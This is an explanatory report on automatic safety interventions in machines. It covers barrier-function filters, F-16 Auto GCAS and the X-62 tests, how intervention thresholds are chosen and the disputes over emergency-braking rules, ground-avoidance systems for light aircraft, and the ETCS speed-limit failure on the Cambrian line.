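A Simplex switch would allow full acceleration until the speed was just under 4 and then brake fully. The barrier filter starts to act earlier and reduces the acceleration gradually. The designer can make it behave more like the switch by choosing a steeper function. With α(*h*) = 5*h*, the driver would still have full acceleration at a speed of 3.5 but almost none at 3.8.

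When a machine has several controls, the filter finds the commands that satisfy the condition with the smallest total squared change from the desired ones. This kind of problem is called a quadratic program. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that anyone can use over the internet, runs such a filter on its swarm of small robots. Its staff could not check every program that visitors submit, so the filter changes the robots' movements just enough to prevent collisions.

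The method works only if every state in the safe set leaves at least one permissible command. Finding a measure with this property is difficult when the controls have limited strength. The designer can instead simulate a fallback and build the conditions from its path, but this takes more computing. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* that the computer must solve *n* + *n*² differential equations in every cycle for a machine with *n* variables. For an aircraft model with eight variables, that is 72 equations, and the computer must then solve the quadratic program as well. Small flight computers may be too slow for this, and certification rules may forbid it.

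It takes less computation to mix the desired command with the fallback's command and increase the fallback's share as the margin shrinks. This avoids the quadratic program and all but *n* of the equations, but the two commands can conflict. van Wijk and colleagues simulated such a mixture on the wall example, where one command was full acceleration and the other full braking. The vehicle's controls oscillated at the edge of the safe set. They propose calculating the smallest fallback share that still satisfies the barrier conditions. In the same simulation, this removed the oscillation and matched the result of the full quadratic program.

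### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS uses the Simplex architecture and simulates its fallback, a roll and 5 g pull-up, in flight. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this maneuver now, and compares that path with the ground height from a digital terrain map plus a buffer.

A simple estimate shows how much height the pull-up takes. If the aircraft flies at a constant speed *V* in a dive of angle γ and pulls *n* times the force of gravity with its wings level, it loses a height of

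(*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

before its path is level, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. At 400 knots and 5 g, this is about 470 feet from a 30-degree dive and about 1,670 feet from a 60-degree dive. An aircraft that is banked or upside down has to roll first, and in a 60-degree dive each second of rolling costs nearly 600 feet more. The last safe height therefore depends on the aircraft's attitude as well as its speed, so a single minimum altitude would be too high for some dives and too low for others.

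On the F-16, this roll and pull-up is the system's only manoeuvre. A related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres, and experimental ground-avoidance systems for small drones and cargo aircraft choose from three or more. With only one manoeuvre, the F-16 system cannot turn away from a ridge too high to climb over, so it has to pull up earlier. But engineers can verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly, and the computer can predict it quickly. Pilots also recognise it from their training, which helped them trust the system. Systems with several manoeuvres commonly wait until only one would still work and then use it.

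The recovery must not create a new danger. Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The designers block the manoeuvre when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to its direction of travel, because a hard pull could then make it uncontrollable. They also block it during aerial refuelling, when another aircraft is close by. The system checks its data sources and does not act if one it needs has failed, because a false attitude from a failed inertial navigation system could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. In all these situations, the pilot has no automatic protection against hitting the ground. When the cause is low speed, the system notifies the pilot.

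Unless the pilot interrupts it, the recovery continues until the computer calculates that the aircraft will clear the terrain. The system then notifies the pilot and returns control immediately, without first climbing to a cruising height. It also records data about every activation.

Auto GCAS entered service on F-16s in autumn 2014, less than two years before the Arizona rescue. The rescue shows that the system can work without a pilot's help, but it does not show how often the system fails. Hobbs and colleagues report that it is 98 per cent reliable and that knowing this figure increased test pilots' trust. That is a good record for a last defence that pilots rarely need, but far short of the one-in-a-billion standard that civil aviation applies to its most serious failures.

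### The X-62 tests

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that acts more gradually than Auto GCAS. They installed it on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified to test new flight software, and flew it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary has a commercial interest in the outcome because he is the chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety software.

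The filter mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

λ = exp(−β·max(0, *h*))

In each cycle the computer simulates the fallback from the aircraft's current state. It sets *h* to the smallest margin it finds, either to a limit along the path or to the safe end state. The constant β determines how close to a limit the aircraft must be before the pilot's share drops noticeably. The fallback's share λ is 5 per cent when β*h* is 3, 37 per cent when β*h* is 1, and 100 per cent at the edge of the safe set, where *h* is 0.

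Suppose the pilot pushes the nose down, commanding 0.5 g, while the fallback commands 2 g. The aircraft gets about 0.6 g when λ is 5 per cent and about 1.05 g when λ is 37 per cent. The safety argument is the same as for the Simplex architecture, because the fallback has full control at the edge of the set and keeps the aircraft inside it.

The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to the left or right, whichever was shorter. Such a turn takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area ahead, and because it is level, it also keeps the aircraft between a floor and a ceiling. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the pilot feels 1/cos φ times gravity, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.9 g at 75. At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, the half-circle takes about 37 seconds and is nearly 5 kilometres across. The computer therefore has to predict the flight much further ahead than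 for a pull-up.

To make this feasible, the team used a simple model with eight variables. It treats the aircraft as a point, leaves out wind and changes in speed, and assumes the aircraft always flies in the direction its nose points.

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the aircraft completed 14 test points over five flights. The team told the pilots to try to break the limits. In the first test, the filter was meant to keep the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g by cutting off any command outside that range, without blending. When the pilot pulled back hard, the command stayed within the limit, but the measured force briefly exceeded it by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response, and to an oversimplified model of that response. They could have prevented it by setting the command limit slightly lower.

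The second test had a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to push through the ceiling, then through the floor. The aircraft stayed between these limits, and λ never quite reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. As soon as the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell and the aircraft responded normally again.

While the pilot pushed against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down because the balance between the two commands kept shifting. Van Wijk and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the flight tests, had found the same weakness in simulation. The test team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the fallback more control near the limit, but chose to leave that control with the pilot. The filter also began to act rather far above the floor, which left the pilot less usable airspace.

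Other tests used a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. The pilot flew straight at it, and the filter gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the boundary, but the aircraft kept to its course. The last tests combined the geofence with the altitude floor and the g limits. In one, the pilot flew away from the boundary, turned back at 75 degrees of bank and headed for it again with the nose down. The filter turned the aircraft away. The aircraft reached the altitude floor at about the same time, and the pilot pulled up hard. The filter allowed the pull but limited the command to 4 g. In another test, the pilot tried repeatedly to break the limits for ten minutes.

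Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, with the aircraft respecting every altitude and geofence limit. The tests used deliberate attacks, which are harder to handle than ordinary flying. But if the tests were independent trials, 14 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in five, at 95 per cent confidence. The limits were also virtual boundaries in open air, so the tests did not cover errors in a terrain map.

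### Where the guarantee ends

A run-time assurance system guarantees safety only if the machine behaves as its designers modelled it. If the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres a second, it is on the edge of its safe set, and the monitor would classify this state as safe. But if its brakes were 10 per cent weaker than the model assumes, it would hit the wall at nearly 1.3 metres a second. Had the designers assumed the weaker brakes, the monitor would have limited the speed at that distance to 3.8 metres a second.

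Engineers can apply the same idea to more complex machines by specifying a range of possible disturbances and requiring the fallback to work for all of them. The computer then simulates a widening band of paths instead of one. A wider range of disturbances gives more protection but shrinks the safe set, so the machine intervenes more often. The method protects only against disturbances that the designers included. On the X-62, the filter's model left out changes in speed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and angle of attack.

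Old measurements can also make a lost state look safe. A vehicle 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3.8 metres per second can just stop. But if the position measurement is half a second old, the vehicle is actually 6.1 metres away and can no longer stop in time. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot faces this problem all the time because its surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes. A monitor can detect a sensor that has stopped reporting, but detecting that an object has moved since the last measurement is harder.

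Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested the effect of an outdated map in a simulation of a robot pressing a button. Without updating the map, they moved the control panel. The robot still pressed the button when the panel was shifted by 30 millimetres, but missed it when the panel was rotated by 5 degrees. It touched nothing forbidden in either run, but these were the only two runs with an outdated map, and a different displacement could have put a forbidden object in the robot's path.

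Once a machine has left its safe set, the guarantee no longer applies. A sudden gust, a fault or an obstacle that appears too close can push it out even if every command was safe. The barrier condition may then have no solution, so a filter that only looks for the nearest safe command has no command to return. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate backup controller for such cases. It may only be able to limit the damage, as AEB does when it can no longer prevent a collision.

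A fallback can also fail because the machine cannot get out of it. Liu and colleagues found such a case with a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset guided the robot's arm to one of two switches on a wall. A barrier filter was meant to keep the tool on the robot's wrist at least 5 centimetres from the other switch. If the operator kept pushing towards the wrong switch at that boundary, the arm was meant to return to its starting position and wait for permission to continue. If the filter could not find a safe command, the arm was meant to hold still while the filter tried again in the next cycle, a fiftieth of a second later.

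In each of 12 rounds, the operator deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong switch. The robot never operated that switch. It operated the right one in ten rounds and could not properly reach it in the other two. The measured distance to the wrong switch fell to 49.04 millimetres, slightly less than the limit, because the arm lagged behind its commands. The switches carried no current, so the study provides no evidence about work on live equipment.

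The filter put the arm on hold 158 times, usually for no more than two cycles, but in one round the hold lasted 61.38 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the wrong switch in the robot's map, and the filter's geometry check could not handle this position. Each time the check rejected the position, the arm held still, so the next check rejected it again. This continued for 3,069 cycles until the operator manually ordered a return. The designers had not set a time limit or provided an automatic way to recover.

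The return movement had a similar weakness. At one place where the team considered standing the robot, the arm's starting position was 4.92 centimetres from the wrong switch, inside the 5-centimetre boundary, so a return would have taken the arm into the area the filter was meant to keep it out of. The team moved the robot back by about 19 centimetres, which put one of the switches out of its reach, and added a check that the starting position is at least 10 centimetres clear. They did not fix the endless hold during the study, and they advise that an operator be ready to end one by hand until the filter has a fallback.

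## Choosing how readily the machine intervenes

Real machines have to act on incomplete evidence, though this report has so far treated the danger as certain and considered only how late the machine can act. A radar echo may come from a stopped lorry or a steel plate in the road, and a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait. If designers let a car brake on slight evidence, it will often brake for nothing (a *nuisance intervention*). If they require strong evidence, it will sometimes fail to brake when it should (a *missed intervention*). Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with the same sensors, changing how much evidence the car needs before it brakes reduces one error and increases the other.

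### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow if the machine does nothing, *C* the cost of a needless intervention and *L* the loss from a missed one. Assume for now that an intervention always prevents the harm and that its cost doesn't matter when it was needed. If the machine intervenes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the cost *C* arises only when there was no danger. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pL*. Intervening is therefore better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

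*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. The machine should brake even if there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing would have happened. If a needless stop were ten times as bad, the threshold would rise to about 9 per cent.

Only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters, so there is no need to put a price on a crash. Someone still has to decide how many needless emergency stops are as bad as one crash, which is a value judgement that measurement can't settle.

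A late intervention may prevent only a share *e* of the loss. The threshold then rises to *C*/(*C* + *eL*). If braking prevents half the loss in the example, the threshold is about 2 per cent instead of 1.

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a machine can often wait. Half a second later it may be clear that the pedestrian has stopped at the kerb. Waiting improves the evidence and does no harm as long as the intervention would still be fully effective, so designers usually apply the rule close to the last moment to act. In a fast car, that moment comes while the driver could still steer round the obstacle, so the system has to intervene or hold off before it is clear whether the driver will steer.

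### Satellites

Most machines never calculate a probability of harm. A car compares times and distances with fixed values, which imply a threshold for the probability. Satellite operators, however, use software to estimate the probability of a collision when tracking data show that two objects will pass close to each other. The satellite moves if the estimate exceeds a set value, commonly 1 in 10,000. SpaceX announced in 2022 that its Starlink satellites would move automatically at 1 in 100,000, and it has since lowered the threshold.

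The threshold rule supports a value of 1 in 100,000 if a collision is about 100,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. That is plausible for Starlink because its electric thrusters use little propellant and the debris from a collision would endanger many other satellites.

The calculated probability depends on how well the operator knows where the objects are. Suppose that two objects collide if their centres come within *R* of each other, and that the operator expects them to pass at a distance *d*. If the prediction has a standard error σ in each direction across the line of approach, and *R* is small, the probability of a collision is approximately

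*R*²/(2σ²) × exp(−*d*²/(2σ²))

If *R* is 10 metres and *d* is 1 kilometre, an error of 200 metres gives a probability of about 1 in 215 million. The probability rises to 1 in 27,000 with an error of 700 metres, then falls to 1 in 190,000 with an error of 3 kilometres. A satellite with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would move only when the error is 700 metres. When the error is 3 kilometres, the operator knows least about where the objects are, and the probability is low only because the possible positions cover such a large area. Operators therefore have to check the quality of the tracking data before they treat a low probability as reassuring.

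### Why most interventions are needless

If a satellite moves when the probability of a collision is exactly 1 in 100,000, the move is needless 99,999 times out of 100,000. These moves disturb no one because the satellite carries no people. People in a car or an aircraft feel every needless intervention, and even a good detector will cause many of them because real dangers are so rare.

Suppose a car's braking system assesses a million situations, 20 of which would end in a crash unless it braked. The system recognises 99 per cent of the dangerous situations and brakes in 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

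| | System brakes | System does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (20) | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmless (999,980) | 1,000 | 998,980 |

The system brakes about 1,020 times, and only 2 per cent of those interventions are necessary. Detecting the last 1 per cent of dangers would hardly change that share. To make half of the interventions necessary, engineers would have to cut the rate of unnecessary braking to a fiftieth of its current level.

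A system like this can still be worth having. With the costs in the first example, the needless stops cost 1,000 and the system prevents a loss of 1,960. But a driver who experiences fifty needless stops for every useful one may switch the system off and lose its protection. A designer can count this risk as part of *C*, though it is hard to estimate before people have used the system for a while.

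### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest study of AEB comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS matched manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* reports that the vehicles belonged to 168 models from model years 2015 to 2023, and that the analysis used about 2.1 million of the crashes. PARTS (2025) found that vehicles with AEB had 49 per cent fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle in front. The reduction was 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and grew to 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023.

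PARTS's follow-up on crashes with injuries, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, estimates the reduction at up to 60 per cent, again largest in the newest models.

Crash records don't show how far each car drove, so a raw count could mislead. The full injury report, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), therefore uses quasi-induced exposure, a method that takes crashes the system cannot affect as a stand-in for time on the road. Suppose that for every 100 such crashes in each group, cars without AEB run into the car in front 100 times and cars with AEB do so 51 times. AEB then appears to prevent 49 per cent of rear-end collisions. The estimate is too high if the cars with AEB also have more careful drivers or other equipment that helps prevent these collisions.

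The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, got a similar result with a method that measures exposure differently and has different weaknesses. It compared the yearly rate of police-reported rear-end crashes per registered vehicle for pickup trucks with and without AEB, in 25 states from 2017 to 2020. FI Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* reports that the rate was 43 per cent lower for trucks with AEB.

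AEB does much less for people outside cars. PARTS found a 9 per cent reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists. One likely reason is darkness, since earlier IIHS research (2024) had shown that pedestrian systems performed poorly at night. A pedestrian who steps into the road also leaves the system less time to brake than a car that has been in view for several seconds.

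None of these studies measures the harm caused by needless braking. If a car stops for a shadow on an empty road, the stop does not appear in any police report.

### False braking in trucks

The evidence on false braking consists mostly of complaints. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 reports that they had braked with no obstacle in the road. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports that some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026. Drivers told regulators that other trucks had braked for an overpass's shadow or a guardrail on a bend. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion piece in Land Line, recounts how Carrie Moore's truck braked for nothing on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly hit the median.

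Nobody can calculate a rate from the eighteen complaints, because the number of unreported needless stops and the miles the trucks covered are unknown. The complaints do show that *C* can be large. A fully loaded truck in the United States can weigh 80,000 pounds, and if it stops without warning on a motorway, the driver behind has to stop too. *L* is also larger for a truck, so a designer cannot tell from weight alone whether the threshold should be higher or lower than in a car.

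Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, told a House committee in 2024 that a tanker with liquid moving around inside needs to brake quite differently from a van trailer full of paper towels. A system set for a heavy load will brake too early when the trailer is nearly empty, and one set for a light load will brake too late when the trailer is full. Measuring the load could reduce both errors.

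In 2021, Congress ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking for trucks, and regulators proposed one in 2023. After truckers objected, the regulators decided to revise it and scheduled a new proposal for 2026.

### The dispute over the American standard for cars

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) for cars and light trucks in May 2024. According to National Law Review, the standard requires a vehicle to avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 miles an hour (100 kilometres an hour). It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles an hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The deadline was 1 September 2029 for large manufacturers and a year later for small ones.

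NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report.

Nearly all new cars already had some form of AEB. Twenty manufacturers had promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, and by the end of 2023 they were fitting it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles. The standard would therefore change how well the systems perform more than how many cars have them.

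The no-contact requirement at 62 miles an hour is the most contentious part. At that speed, a compliant system has to start braking about a second before the driver's last chance to swerve. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, argues that the requirement is practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its president, John Bozzella, predicts that cars built to the standard would behave erratically and confuse their drivers, and that manufacturers might withdraw some models.

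The Alliance and several manufacturers petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the standard. In November NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in a test with a partly hidden pedestrian, but rejected most of their requests. On 17 January 2025 the Alliance challenged the standard in the federal appeals court in Washington. The new administration took office three days later, and in February the court put the case on hold at the government's request.

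On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for mandatory automatic emergency braking to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers and to 2032 for small ones. Jacob (2026) reports in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary. NHTSA also asked for evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

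The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts a final rule extending it. Some trade publications treated the extension as settled. FenderBender, for example, reported that NHTSA "has extended" the deadline, although the same article describes a notice of proposed rulemaking.

CollisionWeek reports that safety advocates called the proposal an unnecessary delay. IIHS had welcomed the standard when NHTSA issued it, but considered even the original five years too long. After the Alliance sued, Consumer Reports replied in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* that NHTSA had already shown that the requirements were feasible, and that the five years were meant to let the weaker systems catch up. Consumer Reports, which tests cars, also found that performance varied widely between models.

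The new tests support the carmakers' claim that many current systems are not good enough. They don't show that a good enough system is impossible, nor do they show how often a car tuned to pass would brake needlessly. The standard includes tests for false activations, but track tests are poorly suited to measuring rare errors. Even 1,000 harmless runs without a false stop would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. In the example above, a rate of 0.1 per cent produced fifty needless stops for every useful one. Data from cars on the road would do more to settle this dispute than further track tests.

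### Why Auto GCAS puts the pilot first

The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same choice, and they put doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions. The system can only prevent collisions if it is switched on. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that frequent false alarms soon led pilots to ignore ground warnings or disable the warning system altogether.

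If a system would prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions when switched on, but one pilot in ten switches it off, it prevents about 88 per cent. A less sensitive system that would prevent 90 per cent does better if every pilot leaves it on.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the designers used a recovery system that the pilot activates by hand to work out what counts as a nuisance. Such a system lets engineers observe when pilots think a recovery is due.

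Researchers have since agreed on a short description of an intervention that is not a nuisance, which is that it should be "timely and aggressive". Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, state it as two conditions:

- The aircraft's path comes down to the safety buffer above the terrain but does not enter it.
- Before the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground, at least one control command reaches the largest value allowed.

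The second condition may sound unpleasant for the pilot, but a gentle recovery has to start earlier than a hard one. For an aircraft at 400 knots in a 30-degree dive, the formula for the height lost in a pull-up gives about 470 feet at 5 g and about 1,780 feet at 2 g. The aircraft is descending at nearly 340 feet a second, so the gentle recovery would have to begin almost four seconds sooner. A pilot who had planned to pull up hard in those four seconds would regard the early intervention as a nuisance.

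Doing no harm limits how aggressive the recovery can be. The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to intervene. Altunkaya and Ozkol designed a system for a simulated F-16 to meet all these requirements. It uses a control barrier function that adapts to the aircraft's speed, pitch and bank, so the computer does not have to predict the whole recovery path in flight. The system avoided the ground in 499 of 500 random dives. These were simulations, so they do not show whether pilots would find the interventions acceptable.

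### Measuring protection and nuisance in light aircraft

Light aircraft fly low mainly to take off and land, which makes it hard to tell normal flying from danger. The FAA paid for a study of a NASA ground-avoidance system adapted for the Cessna 172, a common training aircraft. Hook and colleagues measured separately how well the system protected the aircraft and how much of a nuisance it was.

To measure protection, researchers simulated more than 60,000 combinations of flight conditions and terrain and checked whether the aircraft cleared the ground. The system prevented a collision in 98.45 per cent of cases. It chooses between a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side, and left turns were the least successful, at 96.61 per cent. Many of the failures happened near stalling speed in very mountainous terrain.

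To test for nuisance interventions, the researchers used recordings of real flights near Van Nuys airport in California. Aircraft broadcast their position and velocity about once a second, and the researchers used these data to estimate missing values, such as the angle of bank, and to fill in the moments between broadcasts. They then ran each flight through the system to see whether the system would have intervened. This method tests the system against ordinary flying without putting pilots at risk.

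The recordings covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours between January and April 2021. In 34 per cent of the segments, the system would have intervened at least once when it did not need to. It would have intervened 6,757 times in all, or about twice an hour.

Most of these interventions happened around runways, although the system was already set not to respond to any danger inside a rectangle around each known runway. This setting is an *inhibit condition*, a preset circumstance in which the protection switches off. The researchers reran the flights from March 2021 without it to measure its effect.

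| March 2021, 2,318 flight segments | Runway protection on | Runway protection off |
|---|---|---|
| Segments without an intervention | 932 (40%) | 1,536 (66%) |
| Interventions | 3,482 | 1,819 |

Switching off the protection at runways nearly halved the interventions. Many of the rest came just outside the rectangles, when pilots practised touching down and taking off again. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing interventions within a set distance of the nearest runway instead. This would remove more false alarms but leave aircraft unprotected over a larger area.

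The count of 6,757 includes some recording errors, such as altitudes that suddenly dropped to almost zero. In at least one training flight, several interventions were justified because the pilot was practising emergency landings away from any runway. But a needless intervention close to the ground can itself be dangerous, and Hook and colleagues judge the system's nuisance performance only marginally acceptable.

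Accidents are so rare that even a much lower rate of intervention would be a problem. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a plan for certifying such systems in light aircraft, gives a baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground avoidance could prevent up to 26.2 per cent of fatal accidents, which at that baseline is about one every 390,000 flight hours. At two interventions an hour, the system would intervene roughly 780,000 times for each fatal accident it prevented. The rate is probably higher near a busy training airport than elsewhere, but even one intervention every fifty hours would mean nearly 8,000 for each fatal accident prevented.

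In most of the simulations, the aircraft cleared the terrain by a comfortable distance, so the system could often have waited longer before intervening. A later trigger would cause fewer nuisance interventions, but it would leave less margin for errors in the terrain map or for a weak climb.

Flight tests gave better results. LeClair and colleagues report few nuisance interventions over 53 flights and 61.3 hours, which included flying at 500 feet and near airports. At the Van Nuys rate, there would have been about 120 interventions in that time. The test aircraft ran a different version of the NASA software, and its instruments supplied values that Hook and colleagues had to estimate, so some of the false alarms at Van Nuys may have come from the study's method rather than the system.

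## Setting the limits and keeping them correct

A fast machine applies whatever values it holds, so people control it mainly by choosing those values and keeping them correct. In the March 2021 recordings from Van Nuys, one badly chosen setting accounted for nearly half of the interventions. Someone has to enter each value, check it and remove it when it no longer applies, and different people in different organisations often do these tasks.

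### Who sets the limits

| System | Designers and regulators | Operating organisation | Operator on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | When the car warns and brakes | Usually nothing | The driver may be able to switch it off |
| TCAS | Time thresholds, and altitudes below which advisories stop | How crews must respond to an advisory | The crew can select traffic advisories only |
| Auto GCAS | The manoeuvre, the terrain buffer and the conditions that block it | Training and checklists | The pilot makes sure it is on |
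| ETCS | Safety factors and permanent speed limits | Temporary speed limits | The driver enters the train's data |
| Securities trading | The kinds of limit a broker must have | The amounts | Staff can disconnect a program |

The people nearest to the machine know the most about conditions on the day, but the settings they enter get the least checking. A carmaker can test a braking threshold for years, while a train driver may type in a brake figure a few minutes before departure.

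A temporary setting also needs an end date. A setting that removes protection should end automatically in case people forget about it. For example, if a driver switches off a car's automatic braking, Regulation 152 requires it to come back on the next time the driver starts the car. When a setting adds protection, as a temporary speed limit on a railway does, somebody should have to review it on the end date. It should not lapse automatically, because the reason for it may still exist.

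### What an ETCS driver enters

An ETCS computer receives the line's speed limits and gradients from the trackside, but the driver has to enter or confirm the train's details before departure, including its length, brake performance and maximum speed. If a passenger train always runs with the same coaches, its operator can store these values in advance. On a freight train, the values change whenever staff add or remove wagons, so staff recalculate them from the wagons and the driver types them in.

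The brake entry for such a train is a percentage that compares its braking power with its weight. The computer converts this percentage into a deceleration and uses it to calculate the braking curve. Suppose the computer uses 0.7 metres per second squared, but some wagons' brakes do not work and the train can achieve only 0.5. By the formula √(2ad), where a is the deceleration and d is the distance to the stop, the computer would allow 95 kilometres an hour at 500 metres, when the correct figure is 80. A train that brakes fully from 95 there will pass the stopping point at about 51 kilometres an hour. This calculation leaves out the safety factors in ETCS, which would absorb part of the error. If the entry is too low and the computer uses 0.3, it allows only 62 kilometres an hour at the same point, so the train is safe but slower than it needs to be.

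The maximum speed works differently, because ETCS holds the train to the lowest of all the limits that apply. If the line allows 120 kilometres an hour but one of the wagons is limited to 100, entering 120 as the train's maximum speed means that ETCS will not enforce the wagon's limit, while entering 80 only makes the train late.

The computer uses the train length entered by the driver to decide when the whole train has left a slow section. If a 600-metre train leaves a section with a limit of 60 kilometres an hour and the driver has entered 400 metres, the permitted speed rises 200 metres too early, while the last wagons are still on the slow track. For trains made up of varying wagons, the computer also uses the length to estimate how long the brakes take to build up. If that estimate is too short, a train moving at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres further than calculated for each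 missing second.

The driver has to confirm the data before the computer accepts them. This catches typing errors, but if the paperwork is wrong, the driver will confirm a wrong figure. A brake test on the move checks the figure against how the train actually brakes.

### The lost speed limits on the Cambrian line

Speed limits can also disappear after somebody has entered them correctly, as happened on the Cambrian Coast line in north Wales in October 2017. The account below follows *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

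The line has no trackside signals. A computer at the control centre in Machynlleth sends each train permission to proceed, along with the speed limits, and the train's ETCS equipment displays and enforces both. Signallers enter temporary speed limits at a terminal, and a separate server passes them to the computer. There were seven such limits at the time, all near level crossings where people needed more warning of approaching trains. A person at a crossing who can see 250 metres along the track has 30 seconds' warning of a train travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, and 11 seconds' warning at 80 kilometres an hour.

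Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the computer restarted itself because of a conflict over which train had permission to use a piece of track. It did this ten to twelve times a year as a safety measure. The permanent speed limits were stored in memory that keeps its contents during a restart. The restart erased the temporary limits, which the server was supposed to send again. This time it did not, probably because its database was corrupted.

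The designers had foreseen that the transfer might fail, so signallers had to compare the limits on their display with a printed list kept beside the terminal before trains could run again. But the same part of the server's software handled both the transfer and the display. When it failed, the display kept showing the limits from before the restart, marked in green as active. These limits matched the printed list, and the button for resuming service became available.

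There were two clues. The green markers normally come back one by one after a restart. This time they all came back together, but nobody had told the signallers to watch for that. The server also displayed an error message, but on a screen in an equipment room where nobody worked.

Trains started running again at 7:17 the next morning. The first three drivers over the affected line reported nothing. At about 10:02, the fourth train went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault with the display. Nobody was hurt. Drivers are supposed to know the temporary limits from weekly notices, but RAIB points out that they rely heavily on the display and may trust it over what they remember from the notices.

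Technicians tried several more restarts, then deleted the database and re-entered the limits by hand. A test train ran slowly through the area while its driver confirmed that each limit appeared, and normal service resumed at 3:50 p.m. The repair destroyed data that could have confirmed the cause, because nobody had told the technicians what to save first.

ETCS has to meet the highest of four safety integrity levels, which allows less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The specifications require the data about the railway to be of the same quality as the equipment that uses them. The server met only the second level, so its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. This check could work only if the display got its information by a separate route, but neither of the server's specifications included that requirement. Network Rail, which owns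 the line, reviewed these documents without noticing the omission.

A French high-speed line with a similar system avoided the problem. Its signallers had no terminal on which to check the limits, so Ansaldo stored the limits in permanent memory before the line opened. The company thought this unnecessary in Wales because the signallers there could check the display, so it left the weakness in place.

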